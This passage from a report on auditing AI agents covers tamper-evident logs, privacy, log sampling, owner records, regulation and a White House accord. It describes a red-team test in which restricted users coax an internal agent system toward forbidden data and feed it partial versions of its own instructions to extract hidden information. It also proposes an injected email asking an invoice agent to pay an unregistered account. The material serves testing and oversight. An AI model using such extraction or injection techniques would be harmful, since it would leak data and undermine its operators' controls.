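However, someone who controls the whole log can replace all 20 fingerprints in a fraction of a second. To guard against this, the company could send the last fingerprint of each day to its outside accountants. Any later change to the log would produce a different final fingerprint from the one the accountants hold. Comparing the two wouldn't reveal a change made before the company sent that day's fingerprint.

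A digital signature helps show where an entry came from. If the payment service signs each entry with a secret key, the investigator can confirm that a holder of that key signed it and nobody has altered it since. But a thief who copies the key can sign false entries that look genuine.

Neither method shows that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the payment service records the wrong supplier, the chain preserves the mistake. They also don't show that the log is complete, because a payment on a company card might never enter it. The investigator should therefore compare the log with an independent record. If the bank statement shows 49 payments totalling £8,930 and the log shows 48 totalling £8,450, a £480 payment is missing from the log.

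### Privacy and the volume of logs

A detailed log contains a lot of information about people. The invoice agent reads emails with suppliers' names, phone numbers and bank details. The approval logs also show how long the clerk spends on each request, which the company might be tempted to use to judge the clerk's performance. IMDA warns that agents that share information with each other are more likely to log sensitive data by accident.

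Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data that it no longer needs, which is difficult if the data is in a log that nobody can delete. Chaining makes this harder because removing an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to keep personal data outside the log. The entry for the £480 payment could contain the amount, the time, the approval number and a fingerprint of the invoice email, while the email stays in the mailbox until its deletion date.

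The investigator would lose some evidence this way. After the company deletes the email, the investigator can still use the fingerprint to check whether a copy from someone else is genuine. If nobody has a copy, the investigator can't recover the text from the fingerprint.

Fingerprints of short pieces of data can also reveal the data. A UK bank account number usually has eight digits, so a computer can quickly try the 100 million possibilities until one produces the same fingerprint. The company can prevent this by combining the account number with a long random number before taking the fingerprint. It should store the random number separately and delete it along with the bank details. A design like Terminal 3's, in which the agent sees only reference numbers, avoids some of these problems by keeping bank details out of the agent's logs.

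Companies also have more logs than they can read. If the invoice agent makes five tool calls for each of the 50 invoices it handles a day, it produces 250 log entries. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take just over two hours, well over half the time the agent saves.

IMDA therefore recommends concentrating on high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to databases. Software can raise an alert when an agent attempts something unauthorised or repeats the same call too often. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones might stop the agent until someone has reviewed them.

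A company can review a sample of the remaining records. For its fortnightly audits, Dayos has its IT agent record how it classified each low-risk request and how confident it was. Sampling works well for common faults but often misses rare ones. If five of the invoice agent's 5,000 calls in a month are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. The company should still keep the entries that nobody reads, because an investigator may need them later.

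### What the owner knows

The investigator will also need some information that isn't in any log. Ellison may know, for example, whether two £450 payments to one supplier were for separate deliveries or a split invoice. She also knows what the agent is for, so she can tell when a payment follows the rules but makes no sense for the business.

Ellison can also explain exceptions. Suppose the clerk finished the morning check at 14:00 on 21 January, but the agent had been paying suppliers since 10:00, which looks like a broken rule. Ellison explains that the clerk was ill and that Mercer agreed by phone to let the agent start with a £2,000 limit for the day. If she wrote this down at the time, the investigator can check it against Mercer's account and the payment service's settings. Without that record, her explanation may still be true, but someone might say the same thing to excuse a missed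 check.

Ellison and Mercer can also explain which risks they accepted. Mercer hadn't accepted the risk that caused the £480 loss, even though the loss is far below the £10,000 in the approval record, because he hadn't considered that risk.

Ellison should keep short, dated notes of exceptions, warnings and the reasons for decisions, and store them with the approval record. An owner's memory isn't neutral evidence, especially if the owner may be blamed, and Ellison may have left the company by the time anyone asks.

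### Testing the links before something goes wrong

Before the company has to answer these questions, an assessor, such as an internal auditor or an outside firm, can test whether it could. The assessor should choose which agents and permissions to examine, because a team that chooses its own examples will probably pick those with the tidiest records.

The assessor can pick agents at random from the agent register, find their owners and ask each owner what the agent does and how to stop it. Even if every answer is good, a small sample can miss many problems. If eight of a company's 80 agents have no working owner, a random sample of 20 has about a 9% chance of missing all eight.

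The assessor should also trace permissions in the access system back to their approvals, because starting from approval records would miss permissions that nobody approved. The assessor could check every permission the agents' accounts have to move money and a random sample of their other permissions. For each one, the company should be able to produce the approval, the approver's name and the risk judgement behind it. Asking for the approval in force on a past date would also show whether the company keeps old versions.

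Neither test will find an agent that is missing from the register and has no account of its own. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents "agent sprawl" and warns that it can make an agent's origin hard to trace. The assessor can look for unregistered agents in sources that the register doesn't depend on, such as bills from AI providers, employees' expense claims and network traffic to AI services. Mondaq advises financial firms mapping their own exposure to include AI that their suppliers use, so the assessor should ask suppliers too.

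Finally, the assessor can use a test environment to try to make an agent do something forbidden. IMDA describes a test at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company whose internal system uses agents to answer staff's questions about the business. The consultancy Knovel Engineering wanted to know whether employees could use the system to get information they had no right to see.

Knovel tested seven user accounts against four areas of the business. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually moved their questions towards forbidden subjects. For example, someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorised users received, which could reveal leaks that weren't obvious from a single answer. They also showed the system partly correct versions of its own instructions and tool calls,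 to see whether it would correct them or fill in hidden information. IMDA's summary explains the method but gives no results.

For the invoice agent, the assessor could email a test copy and ask it to pay an unregistered account. The assessor must first confirm that the copy can't reach a real bank account. If the payment service refuses the payment, the assessor should also check that it logged the refusal, that the log entry leads to the right approval and that Ellison received an alert. A few attempts are enough if the refusal comes from a fixed rule in the payment service. If it depends on the model, the assessor needs many more, because even if 20 attempts all fail, the 95% confidence interval for an attacker's success rate extends to about 17%.

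### Regulators and outside auditors

Regulators are beginning to expect this kind of evidence. According to The Paypers (2026), the FCA said on 19 October that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance". A sensible way to apply this is to keep collecting evidence while an agent runs and rely on it only while the conditions under which it was collected still hold. An auditor who examined the invoice agent on 29 January might have found everything in order, but that conclusion would have been out of date 12 days later, when the supplier portal opened.

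The FCA also plans to work with industry, other regulators and leading AI labs on a framework for agentic finance, which will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Legal 500 reports that, in the same speech, Jessica Rusu called near-miss reporting for agentic AI a regulatory priority. Firms can only report the near-misses they notice, so they will need to log refused requests and have someone review them.

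The FCA's guidance of 24 November calls for controls that manage an agent's risks in real time and under stress, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA will also look at how firms' agent-based services develop over time. Firms that break existing rules could face fines, and the FCA can ban individuals from regulated work.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, agreeing to let outsiders check their safety controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor that assesses them, and an independent board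 committee that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

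The standards are voluntary, although CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called them "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract before anyone has tested its controls.

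An outside check can find gaps even at a company that already monitors its agents. In October 2026, METR, an AI evaluation group, found that OpenAI's monitoring did not cover all of its internal agents' activity, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools.

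The accord's auditors will examine the AI companies' controls, not how each customer uses the models. If the invoice agent's model comes from one of the six, Mercer could ask the provider what its auditor found before he renews the approval in May. A good result would be some evidence about the model, but the auditor wouldn't know that suppliers can now change their own bank details.
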